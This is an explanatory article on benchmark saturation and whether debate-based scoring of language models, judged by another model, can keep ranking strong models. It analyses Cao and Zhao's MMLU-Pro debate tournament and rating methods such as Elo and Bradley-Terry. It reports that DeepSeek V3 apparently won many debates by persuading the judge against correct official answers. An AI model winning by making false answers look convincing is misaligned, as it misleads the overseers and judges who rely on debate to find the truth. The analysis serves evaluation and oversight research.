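# Can debate-based scoring of AI models avoid saturation?

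## What saturation is, and why debate was proposed as a way round it

Debate-based scoring is a way of ranking language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, a judge (usually a third model) reads the transcript and names a winner, and each model is scored on the debates it wins. The more common way to compare models is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are simple to run, but strong models eventually answer nearly all the questions correctly, after which the best models' scores bunch together near the top. Advocates of debate say their method avoids this because the opponents improve along with the model under test.

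### How a fixed benchmark runs out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives a problem, may reason at length and run Python code, and must submit a short program that returns the answer. The score is the share of problems the model gets right, with missing answers counted as wrong. Tier 4 has 43 problems, and Epoch normally reports results on the 41 that it keeps private.

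A model that solves all 41 problems scores 100%, and so does any better model. The test's ceiling is the level of ability above which every model gets the same result. The test also has a floor, because models that solve nothing all score zero even if their abilities differ. The measurement range is the span of ability between the floor and the ceiling. Resolution is the smallest difference in ability that a test can detect with a given number of trials. With 41 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 2.4 percentage points, and a single run cannot show a smaller difference.

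Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest of four tiers, to FrontierMath in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, each condensing weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best score at launch was about 5%, and that Epoch warned on its sample problems page that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

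The two figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. That cannot explain much of the rise. Even if the best model at launch had solved all 12 corrected problems but been marked wrong, its true score would have been only about a third. But errors in an answer key do put a test's real ceiling below 100%, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the key is wrong.

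"Saturated" needs a more exact meaning than "nearly everything right". Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of reliable discriminative power among the top models, and they require two things: the leading scores are statistically alike, and they lie close to the highest level the test seems to allow. Matching human performance is not enough, because models at or above the human level may still get clearly different scores. To decide whether two scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ are alike, they compare the gap with its standard error,

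SE = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n* + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*n* ),

where *n* is the effective number of questions. A gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors counts as noise.

On Tier 4, for example, the runner-up that QbitAI lists, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 90.2%. Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems and Fable 5 solved 37. The gap is 7.4 points and the margin of noise is about 10, so the test cannot reliably place Astra above Fable 5. (By default, Akhtar and colleagues count a test as smaller than it is, which would widen the margin further.) Comparing the results problem by problem does not make the ranking reliable either. In the best case for Astra, it solved three problems that Fable 5 missed, and Fable 5 solved none that Astra missed. If the two models were equally good, three such differences would all favor Astra one time in eight.

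Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The most consistent predictors were age and size, with more saturation in older tests and those with fewer questions. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. They use the term "stagnation" for cases where the leading models score alike but well below the maximum. A new kind of model may later spread those scores out again.

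The requirement of being near the top hardly applies to a score with no maximum. Saturation then means only that models get the same score despite differing in the ability the test is meant to measure.

People usually respond to a saturated benchmark by writing a harder one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this sequence in mathematics from grade-school arithmetic through competition problems to FrontierMath. Each new test took more specialised people to write and more work to check, and models saturated it faster. Models took roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, whereas xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school competition, almost as soon as they were released. Marro and colleagues worry that people will soon be unable to write questions hard enough for the best models, or to verify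 the answers. A test whose difficulty comes from the models themselves would avoid at least the first of these problems.

### Three things "no ceiling" can mean

The phrase "no ceiling" covers three different properties, and arguments for debate tend to slide between them.

It can mean that the scale has no maximum. A percentage can't go above 100, but an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, has no upper limit. A player who keeps beating 2,000-rated opponents goes above 2,000, and someone who keeps beating that player goes higher still.

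It can also mean that the test can always be made harder, as in mathematics, which will not run out of problems soon. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored zero.

Or it can mean that the score still separates the strongest models, which is what anyone choosing between them wants to know. A supply of harder questions doesn't guarantee this. The Erdős test leaves plenty of room above Astra's score, but four different systems got exactly the same score on it.

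An open-ended scale can still give a better model the same score as a worse one. In an invented example, four models, A, B, C and D, are each better at reasoning than the one before. Every pair debates 110 times in front of the same judge, and the results are summarised as Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. B beats A in 100 of their 110 debates, so if A has 1,000 points, B has 1,400. C beats B by the same margin and gets 1,800. D finds real mistakes in C's arguments, and C finds none in D's, but the mistakes are too subtle for the judge to follow, and each model wins 55 debates. D does exactly as well against B as C did, so D's rating is also 1,800.

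| Model | True order of ability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | weakest | 1,000 |
| B | third | 1,400 |
| C | second | 1,800 |
| D | strongest | 1,800 |

The arithmetic allows scores above 1,800. If a fifth model beat D in 100 of 110 debates, it would score 2,200. But with this judge, a fifth model, however good, would split its debates with D as D did with C, and it would also score 1,800. The test is therefore saturated at C's level of ability, even though the scale has no upper limit.

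A scale with a maximum score can also separate the best models. An exam marked out of 100 does so when they score 40 and 60, provided it has enough questions. So a scale without a maximum is neither necessary nor sufficient for separating models.

Some formats aim both to make tests harder and to distinguish between models. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) revives the mathematical duels of Renaissance Italy, in which two rivals set each other problems. One model writes a puzzle and supplies its own solution, the other tries to solve it, and a computer checks both. Henniger and Poesia say that such a contest avoids saturation "by design", since a stronger model can in principle always surpass the earlier ones. In their tournament of 18 models, the two leaders, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, solved 98.9% and 97.6% of the valid puzzles they faced, both close to the maximum. They differed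 much more in setting puzzles than in solving them. GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of the rounds in which it was the setter, while GPT-5.5 won only 38.2%.

A puzzle duel needs a puzzle whose solution a program can check. Debate is designed for questions whose answers no program can check, so it uses a judge instead.

### Debate, from supervision to ranking

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate between AI systems as a way to train them, rather than score them, when they know more than the people supervising them. If a person cannot tell whether an answer is right, a second system can look for flaws in it and point them out.

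In the basic debate game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. Because only one can win, each debater has a reason to expose what its opponent got wrong or left out.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. The judge only has to weigh each point once a debater raises it, without having to think of the passport or the expedited service unaided.

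Debate then depends on whether good play favours the truth. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a question to test by experiment in each setting, and support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how difficult it is to solve problems and check solutions.

The same paper points out that an amateur at the board game Go who can't assess a professional's moves can still make a fair guess at which of two professionals is better by watching them play a game. The winner is probably the better player. Similarly, a judge who is less capable than two language models could rank them by watching them debate.

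In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) were among the first to score models through debate. They argued that fixed question sets leak into the training data of later models, and that scoring by human readers is slow and expensive. So they had models debate open questions, with another language model as judge, and ranked them by how many topics they won. They acknowledged that a weak judge would reward models for convincing it that their arguments are factual, whether or not they are.

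The 2018 proposal was to use debate to supervise models, with the aim of getting a trustworthy answer. When debate is used to rank models, the organisers want to compare the debaters. They don't need the answer, and often they already have it.

### Win rate and judge accuracy

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures of debate results that are easy to confuse. A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over two runs in which the debaters swap answers so that neither benefits from having the easier side. It can be computed without knowing the correct answer. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer, which does require an answer key. Khan and colleagues measure it in debates between two copies of the same model.

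A model's win rate and the judge's accuracy don't determine each other. For example, when a model debates a copy of itself and the two swap sides, the average win rate must be 50%, but the judge's accuracy in those debates could be anything from zero to 100%.

A model can also win most of its debates while the judge does no better than chance. Suppose model X debates model Y twice on each of 100 questions, defending the correct answer once and the incorrect answer once, and wins 90 of the 100 debates on each side. Its win rate is 90%. The judge was right in 90 debates when X had the correct answer but in only 10 when X had the incorrect one, so it was right in 100 of 200 debates, or half the time. In these debates, X is clearly better than Y at persuading the judge, whether or not the answer it defends is correct.

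Research on supervision is mostly about accuracy, but the claim that debate scores have no upper limit is about win rates and the rankings built on them. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) makes the strongest version of this claim. In its method, one model defends the official answer to an exam question and another attacks it. According to the paper, ordinary question sets have fixed performance ceilings, whereas the adversarial nature of debate gives a "theoretically unlimited measurement range".

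In the sense used for Tier 4, a score has unlimited range only if it keeps changing with ability however strong the models get. Cao and Zhao's basic score, a count of debates won, has a maximum, but to reach it a model would have to out-argue every opponent on every question, which they call an exceptionally high bar. They add that the organisers can switch to harder questions as these appear, and that weaker judges can reliably assess stronger debaters. Their argument depends mostly on the last point, because better opponents and harder questions keep the contest difficult but don't ensure that the judge can tell the debaters apart. In the invented example, C and D also had a difficult contest, and the judge scored it as a draw.

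## How exam questions are turned into debates and scored

Cao and Zhao build their debates from an existing exam. Their main experiment uses MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to chemistry, usually with ten options per question. The method needs only the questions and the official answers, so it costs far less to set up than a new exam.

### From a question to a verdict

Suppose an exam asks, "Which of these can cause inflation?", and the official answer is "rapid growth in the money supply". The organisers delete the wrong options and keep the question and the official answer. One model, Pro, receives both and argues that the answer is right. The other model, Con, also sees the official answer but is told that the system has rejected it as incorrect. Con must propose a different answer, perhaps "a sharp rise in oil prices", and argue for it.

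Deleting the wrong options lets Con pick the most defensible alternative it can find. With the original list, Con would often have to defend something obviously false. Cao and Zhao also rejected fully open debates, in which both sides bring their own answers, because both answers might be wrong and the judge's biases would then have more influence.

The two models argue in rounds, and each sees what the other has said so far. The judge reads the transcript without the answer key and replies "positive" if Pro has made the stronger case, "negative" if Con has, or "continue" if it wants another round. A debate lasts between two and five rounds. If the judge hasn't picked a winner after five, Pro wins for lasting that long. The judge only has to decide who argued more convincingly, and its instructions include the line "You do not need to determine the correct answer yourself".

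The two models then swap sides and debate the same question again. Every pair of models debates every question this way, and a model's basic score is the number of debates it wins.

Cao and Zhao report 5,500 debates and "over 11,000" rounds in their main experiment, an average of barely more than the minimum of two rounds per debate. If there were fewer than 12,000 rounds, at most about 6% of the debates went to five rounds, so the rule that favours Pro in undecided debates made little difference.

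### The main tournament

The main experiment used 50 randomly chosen MMLU-Pro questions and eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier and long since overtaken. Each of the 55 possible pairs debated every question twice, for a total of 5,500 debates. OpenAI's GPT-4o, itself one of the debaters, judged every debate. Each model also answered the questions as an ordinary exam.

| Model | Exam score | Debates won (of 1,000) |
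|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 263 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

The debate and exam rankings mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. Mixtral 8×7B ranked three places higher in debate than on the exam, and Claude 3.5 Haiku two places higher. GPT-4o ranked two places lower in debate, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself as judge.

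Cao and Zhao think the differences reflect deeper reasoning that the exam misses, which may be true, but an exam of 50 questions is too short to tell. By the formula that Akhtar and colleagues use, a reliable gap would have to be about 17 points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 80% is not reliably better than GPT-4o's 72%. In debate, Sonnet leads by almost 14 points, and the margin of error would be only about 4 if all 1,000 debates were independent. The real margin is wider because the debates reuse the same 50 questions. Debate probably does distinguish the models more finely here, but part of the gain comes from running more trials. A longer exam would also have helped, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions to draw on.

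Stronger models typically won 70–90% of their debates against weaker ones. The results were also almost perfectly transitive, meaning that if A beat B and B beat C, then A beat C. With both roles combined, Cao and Zhao found a single marginal exception among the 55 pairs. If coin tosses had decided which model won each pair, about 41 of the 165 possible groups of three would have formed a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. So the debates measured some consistent difference between the models, but it may not have been in reasoning, because a contest in fluent writing could produce equally transitive results.

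Cao and Zhao repeated the exercise with five openly available models on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions. Meta's Llama 4 Scout won between 78% and 87% of its debates against each of the others, and there were no loops. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because with five models coin tosses would give a perfect order 12% of the time, and second place was nearly a tie, with Llama 3.1 8B winning 51% of its debates against Mixtral 8×7B. Llama 4 Scout, the strongest debater, also judged all the debates, including its own, so the tournament did not test whether weak judges can assess strong debaters.

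No model came close to full marks on the exam in the main experiment. The results show that debate can rank models in a range where an exam also works, given enough questions. They can't show whether debate can still rank them once the best models answer nearly everything correctly.

### Memorised answers

To see whether debate is vulnerable to leaked exam answers, Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the test questions. Its exam score rose from 50% to 82%. In debate, it won 46% of the time against the original version, and its win rate against DeepSeek V3 went from 17% to 16%.

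Cao and Zhao say that the trained model debated worse. But each pair of models had only 100 debates, and two equal models could easily produce 46 wins out of 100 by chance. The drop against DeepSeek V3 was one debate. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that memorising the answers brought no large benefit.

Both debaters receive the official answer in their instructions, so having memorised it gives a model no advantage. Memorised arguments might be more useful. Cao and Zhao planned to publish their transcripts, and a model trained on those could learn which attacks work against each official answer, though they didn't test this.

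Resistance to leaks is valuable, but it doesn't prevent saturation, because exam scores also approach the maximum as models get better at the subject.

### How high the win count can go

Each model in the main tournament debated ten opponents on 50 questions, taking each of the two roles once per question against each opponent. DeepSeek V3 won 759 of its 1,000 debates.

Every debate has exactly one winner, so the eleven models' win counts always add up to 5,500 and average 500. The average exam score, which was 59%, would rise if all the models improved, but the average number of debate wins would stay at 500 even if the organisers replaced all eleven models with much better ones. Win counts can therefore only show how the models compare with each other.

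Models can also tie for first well below the maximum score. If two models won every debate against the other nine, each would have 900 wins. If they also split the 100 debates between them evenly, both would finish on 950. If Pro won every debate, all eleven models would finish on 500, however much their abilities differed.

Running every possible debate takes a lot of compute, so Cao and Zhao propose testing each new model against selected reference models and reusing the stored results of earlier debates. A few opponents should be enough because the order is nearly transitive. A new model that beats one reference model and loses to another probably belongs between them, and choosing each opponent to halve the remaining range would place it among eleven reference models after at most four opponents.

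This shortcut doesn't work for a newcomer that beats the best reference model, because its place in the order doesn't show how much better it is. If a newcomer won all 1,100 debates against the eleven 2024 models, a later, better newcomer would also win all 1,100. A fixed pool of opponents can therefore saturate, just as a fixed set of questions can. To separate the two newcomers, the organisers would have to let them debate each other or find other opponents strong enough to beat at least one of them sometimes.

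So the "theoretically unlimited measurement range" can't refer to the win count. It could refer to a rating calculated from the wins, such as the TrueSkill rating that Cao and Zhao chose for their published benchmark, or to a pool that keeps gaining stronger opponents.

### Losing with the official answer

Mistral 7B, the weakest of the eleven models, won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when defending the official answer. Cao and Zhao present this as evidence that their method identifies real competence. But it also means that DeepSeek V3 won 45 out of 50 debates while arguing against the official answer.

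In many of those debates, DeepSeek V3 argued against an answer it had chosen itself. It scored 74% on the exam, so it picked the official answer to 37 of the 50 questions. It lost only five debates as Con against Mistral 7B. Even if all five were on those 37 questions, it won the other 32 by arguing against its own exam answers.

The judge seems to have sided with the better debater, almost regardless of which answer that debater defended. If DeepSeek V3 had won all 50 debates in which it was Pro, the judge would still have chosen the official answer in only 55 of the pair's 100 debates. In the published figures for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 won 88% of debates when defending the official answer and 78% when attacking it, so the judge chose the official answer in exactly 55 debates out of 100. In the debates between the two versions of Llama, which were about equally good, the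 judge chose it in 52. Both results are compatible with a judge whose choices didn't depend on which answer was official.

It is tempting to conclude that DeepSeek V3 talked the judge out of the truth 45 times. There are at least two other possibilities.

Some answers in the key may be wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the exam MMLU-Pro is based on, contain errors. At that rate, about three of the 50 questions would be faulty, though the rate in MMLU-Pro may differ. So few errors can't explain much of the result, especially as DeepSeek V3 agreed with the key on most of the questions.

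Con's answer may also be as good as the official one. In the inflation example, growth in the money supply and a jump in oil prices are both reasonable answers once the options are deleted. The exam question had one correct answer only because the oil price wasn't among the options. Some exam questions make no sense without their options.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether MMLU-Pro questions still work without their answer options. They had a language model rate each question on this and kept about 5,500 of the 12,000. Two people then checked 800 of those by hand. Both agreed that the question was specific enough and had a single correct answer in only 493 cases, or 62%.

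If Cao and Zhao's random sample was typical, at least 19 of its 50 questions (38%) probably lacked a single clear answer. The number rises to about 36 if every question that Chandak and colleagues filtered out at the start was also unsuitable. Such questions could account for most of DeepSeek V3's 45 wins as Con. But at least nine wins on the higher estimate, and at least 26 on the lower, came on questions with one clear answer, which is too many for a few wrong answer keys to explain.

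So DeepSeek V3 probably won a number of debates against a correct answer, since the judge was told only to choose the stronger case. Mistral 7B scored 34% on the exam, so on most questions it was defending an answer it had not found itself and may not have been able to explain. If the aim is to measure reasoning, a model that can't explain a correct answer arguably deserves to lose. But a model that wins by making a false answer look better has shown skill at persuasion, and its win counts the same as one earned by reasoning.

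Cao and Zhao acknowledge that debate might reward persuasiveness over correctness. They expect the problem to shrink as questions get harder, because rhetoric without substance won't work in fields like mathematics and medicine. That seems true if the judge knows the field, but harder questions also make it more difficult for a judge who doesn't to notice that the substance is missing.

Pairing strong debaters with weak ones may be part of the problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with less trained ones. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. They measured this by having each model debate a copy of itself, so the correct and incorrect answers always had equally skilled debaters. A ranking tournament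 has to pair unequal models, so the weaker model often defends the correct answer.

The transcripts could show how much each explanation contributes. Cao and Zhao promised to release the 50 questions and the debate logs, but according to their page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *DebateQA Benchmark Dataset*, the dataset is empty and the files will follow. Rerunning the debates on the 493 questions that passed the hand check would be another way to find out. If Mistral 7B won far more than 10% of those as Pro, ambiguous questions were the main cause.

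If wins depend mainly on persuasiveness, debate scores could keep separating models long after the judge can no longer tell better reasoning from worse. The test would then be saturated as a measure of reasoning, even though the ranking still looked informative.

### The argument for an unlimited range

Cao and Zhao expect debate to keep working even up to superintelligence. Their argument has four premises:

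1. Opponents improve. As stronger models join the pool, each model faces stronger opposition.
2. A perfect score requires beating every opponent on every question, which is practically out of reach.
3. Any question set with official answers can supply the debates, including sets harder than any that exist today.
4. Weaker judges suffice, because a debater has to make its reasoning explicit enough for a less capable judge to assess.

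The pool of opponents improves only if the organisers keep adding new models. The experiments barely tested this, because the only model added to the main pool was the version of Llama trained on the test questions, which was no stronger than the original. Even if a perfect score is hard to reach, two models of unequal ability can still tie below it, as C and D did in the invented example.

The GPQA tournament is some evidence that other question sets will work, but the questions must have a single correct answer even without their options. When Chandak and colleagues applied this requirement to MMLU-Pro, they lost many questions in law, psychology and history.

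Their study also suggests that some of the added difficulty comes from removing the answer options rather than from the debate itself. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it succeeded on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, where guessing would give 10%. Removing the options takes away such shortcuts. When they had models write their own answers to the questions that suited this format in GPQA Diamond, a selection of the best GPQA questions, scores fell by more than 20 percentage points. An old exam can therefore regain some of its use without a debate, but only once, because models can eventually reach 100% on written answers too.

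Cao and Zhao base their claim that weaker judges suffice on Khan and colleagues' results and on their own test, in which six of seven judges ranked four debaters in the same order. More recent results on judge accuracy are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the correct claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. However, Carro and colleagues measured accuracy, and a judge with poor accuracy can still tell two unequal debaters apart, as in the example of models X and Y.

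## What ratings can and cannot extend

A win count has a maximum, so only the ratings that organisers calculate from wins could give debate scores an unlimited range. Unlike a win count, a rating depends on how strong the beaten opponents were.

### From wins to points

Most rating methods give each model a single number and assume that the gap between two numbers determines how often one model beats the other. On the Elo scale, the higher-rated model's chance of winning is

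win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

Solving for the gap gives

gap = 400 × log₁₀( *p* / (1 − *p*) ),

where *p* is the win probability. DeepSeek V3 won 76% of its debates in Cao and Zhao's main tournament. A model that wins 76% of the time against one opponent has odds of 3.17 to one. The logarithm of 3.17 is 0.50, so the model is about 200 points ahead. At 99%, the odds are 99 to one and the gap is about 798 points.

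The formula spreads out win rates near 100%. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 400 points, twice as much as raising it from 50% to 76%. The formula also magnifies the effect of luck. In a match of 100 debates, 98 wins correspond to 676 points and 99 wins to 798, so a single verdict can change the result by 122 points.

The Bradley-Terry method uses the same formula and chooses the ratings that make the full set of results most probable. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind a well-known public ranking of chatbots, works this way. Elo's own method instead adjusts the ratings after every game. The winner gains *k* × (1 − its predicted chance of winning), and the loser drops by the same amount. With *k* = 32, a common choice in chess, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal and about 3 for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

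Elo ratings depend on the order of play because each game adjusts the ratings from earlier games. That suits chess players, who improve or decline over time. *am-ELO* (2025) argues that this dependence makes little sense for language models, which don't change between comparisons.

*RankJudge* (2026), a paper on a method for rating AI judges, points out that when every pair of competitors meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks them in the same order as their win counts. In that case, it can't separate two models with equal wins. Ratings are more useful when models have faced different opponents.

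### Undefeated models

The Elo scale has no top because the formula never gives a win probability of exactly 100%. But how far up the scale a test can place a model depends on the results.

Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another in all five of their games. The best-fitting win probability is 100%, which corresponds to an infinite rating gap. More generally, finite Bradley-Terry ratings exist only if every group of competitors has both beaten and lost to someone outside the group. A new model that wins all its debates does not meet this condition.

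The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about the ratings made before seeing the results. One simple version adds a few imaginary games to the record. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives each player one win and one loss against an imaginary average player. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) adds half a win for each side in every pair that met.

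Suppose one model beats another in 100 debates out of 100. Adding half an imaginary win for each model gives a rating gap of 921 points, and adding a whole win for each gives 802. Glickman also shows how to choose the size of this addition so that winning a single game implies a 99% chance of winning the next, which would give a gap of almost 1,600 points. The gap differs across the same 100 debates only because of the prior, which is the number of imaginary wins added.

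A record of 100 straight wins sets a minimum for the rating gap between two models, but no maximum. A model with a 97% chance of winning each debate would win 100 in a row about one time in twenty, so with 95% confidence the true gap is at least about 600 points. Showing a gap of at least 1,000 points would take almost 1,000 straight wins, and every further 400 points takes ten times as many. These figures assume that the debates are independent, which they are not if they reuse the same questions.

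### How judge errors limit the gap

More debates don't help if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that a faultless judge would give a model a share *p* of its debates against some opponent, and that the actual judge reverses a share *e* of the verdicts at random. The model keeps (1 − *e*) of the debates it should win and gains *e* of those it should lose, so its observed win rate is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

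Even if *p* is 100%, the observed rate is only 1 − *e*. With *e* = 10%, no model can be expected to win more than 90% of its debates, and no two models can appear more than about 382 points apart.

| Win rate with a faultless judge | True gap | Observed win rate (*e* = 10%) | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 200 | 70.8% | 154 |
| 90% | 382 | 82.0% | 263 |
| 99% | 798 | 89.2% | 367 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 89.9% | 380 |

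Two models whose true ratings are 798 and 1,200 points above the same opponent's would appear only 13 points apart. Each would need about 14,000 debates against that opponent to show a reliable difference.

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, use the same formula for luck. In their model, a coin toss decides a share *α* of games and skill decides the rest, which is equivalent to a judge with *e* = *α*/2. They estimate *α* from the results, since luck makes win rates level off below 100% however unequal the players are. They found little sign of luck in most of the sports and games they studied.

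Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested the consistency of four AI judges by having them compare the same pairs of answers ten times with unchanged settings. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. But a low flip rate doesn't mean a low error rate, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

The questions can impose the same limit even if the judge is perfect. On some questions, one side may be so much easier to defend that it wins no matter which model argues it. When the models swap sides, each wins one debate, even if one model is much stronger. If a fifth of the questions are like this, no model can win more than 90% of its debates.

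### Ladders of opponents

Organisers can get past the limit by placing other models between the two they want to compare. With enough models in between, the ratings could show a gap of any size. Suppose that eleven models are each truly 200 points better than the next, and that the judge reverses 10% of verdicts. Neighbours then appear 154 points apart, and the ten gaps add up to about 1,540 points, which is less than the true 2,000 but four times the largest gap that a direct match could show.

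This works only if the judge can still tell neighbouring models apart at every step. If *e* reaches 50%, the observed win rate is 50% whatever the true difference, so the step gives no information about which model is better. This happens between C and D in the invented example of models A to D.

The ladder also needs models to serve as steps. If a new model is far ahead of all the others, the size of its lead remains uncertain until another model appears in between. Errors also accumulate with each step. With 100 debates per step and a 76% win rate, the standard error of each step is about 41 points. Over ten steps it grows to about 129, so the margin of error on the whole ladder is about 250 points either way.

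Adding up the rating steps also assumes that the total predicts the result of a match between the competitors at the two ends. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo relies on this assumption. High-rated and low-rated players seldom meet on the chess site Lichess, so few games could reveal a discrepancy between the predicted and actual results.

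All five models faced each other in Cao and Zhao's tournament on GPQA, a graduate-level exam, so indirect comparisons can be checked against direct results. Llama 4 Scout finished first and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal last. Each of the other three models can be used to compare them indirectly.

| Model in between | Scout beat it | It beat Phi-4 | Sum of the two gaps | Predicted win rate, Scout against Phi-4 |
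|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 83% | 495 | 95% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 83% | 82% | 539 | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 71% | 396 | 91% |

Scout won 87% of its debates against Phi-4, which implies a gap of only 330 rating points. Each pair debated 896 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the two larger discrepancies.

A judge that reversed 12% of verdicts at random would explain most of the shortfall, and so would a question set in which one side always wins on 24% of the questions. With a correction for the reversals, the three routes predict 87%, 88% and 86%. The correction doesn't fit every result, though. The corrected prediction through Mistral 7B is that Llama 3.1 8B would beat Phi-4 78% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%.

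A Bradley-Terry fit to all ten pairings puts Scout about 435 points above Phi-4. That gap is between the one implied by their direct result and those implied by the two longer ladders. It would have been larger if the two models had never debated each other, so a leader's rating depends partly on which debates the organisers run.

Debates between distant models are still worth running because they help reveal judge errors. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), an inconsistent verdict is strong evidence of a judge's mistake when the models are far apart, but weak evidence when they are nearly equal. Organisers could use distant pairs to estimate the error rate and close pairs to rate the models.

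### What a relative scale loses

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model would not change any prediction. Organisers therefore have to fix the scale, often by setting the average rating. Ratings, like win counts, then stay the same if every model in the pool improves by the same amount.

Reference models solve this problem for a time. If the organisers keep last year's models in the pool unchanged, this year's models will rise above them, and the gap in ratings will show how much progress was made. This works only if the reference models win occasionally. If two new models both beat every reference model in every debate, the ratings can't separate them, because any prior that treats them alike will give them identical ratings. Similarly, *RankJudge* discards test items on which all the judges give the same verdict, because those items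 contain no information about which judge is better.

Some benchmarks compare every model with a single old one. Ayyagari's study used two of them, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed version of GPT-4. Scores on these benchmarks have a maximum of 100%, like exam scores.

Organisers can extend the scale step by step by replacing outdated reference models with newer ones. A rating from one year is then comparable with one from several years earlier only if every step in between was accurate. If judge errors shrink each step from 200 points to 154, the scale will understate progress by almost a quarter.

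The leading model is the hardest to measure because it has no equal to debate. A debate gives the most information about a rating gap when either side could win. When one model wins 99% of the time, about 25 debates give as much information as one debate between equals. Having the leading model debate a copy of itself wouldn't help, because its win rate would average 50% however strong it was.

### What happens when a model joins

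To choose a rating method for their published benchmark, Cao and Zhao added a twelfth model to their eleven reference models, the version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on the test questions. They rejected Elo because its ratings depend on the order of the debates and are unstable when some matches are missing. They then compared Bradley-Terry with TrueSkill, which stores both an estimated skill and an uncertainty for each player.

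| | DeepSeek V3, before and after | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before and after | DeepSeek V3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1,963 → 1,981 | 1,881 → 1,904 | 82 → 77 |
| TrueSkill | 492.0 → 489.4 | 468.1 → 468.2 | 23.9 → 21.2 |

Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill because its scores moved less. But TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry ratings have different units, and most of the movement in the Bradley-Terry ratings came from keeping their average at 1,500. The newcomer entered at 1,244, so the other eleven had to rise by an average of 23 points. Apart from that shift, DeepSeek V3 fell by about 5 points, the original Llama 3.1 8B rose by about 5, and the rest moved by no more than about 1.

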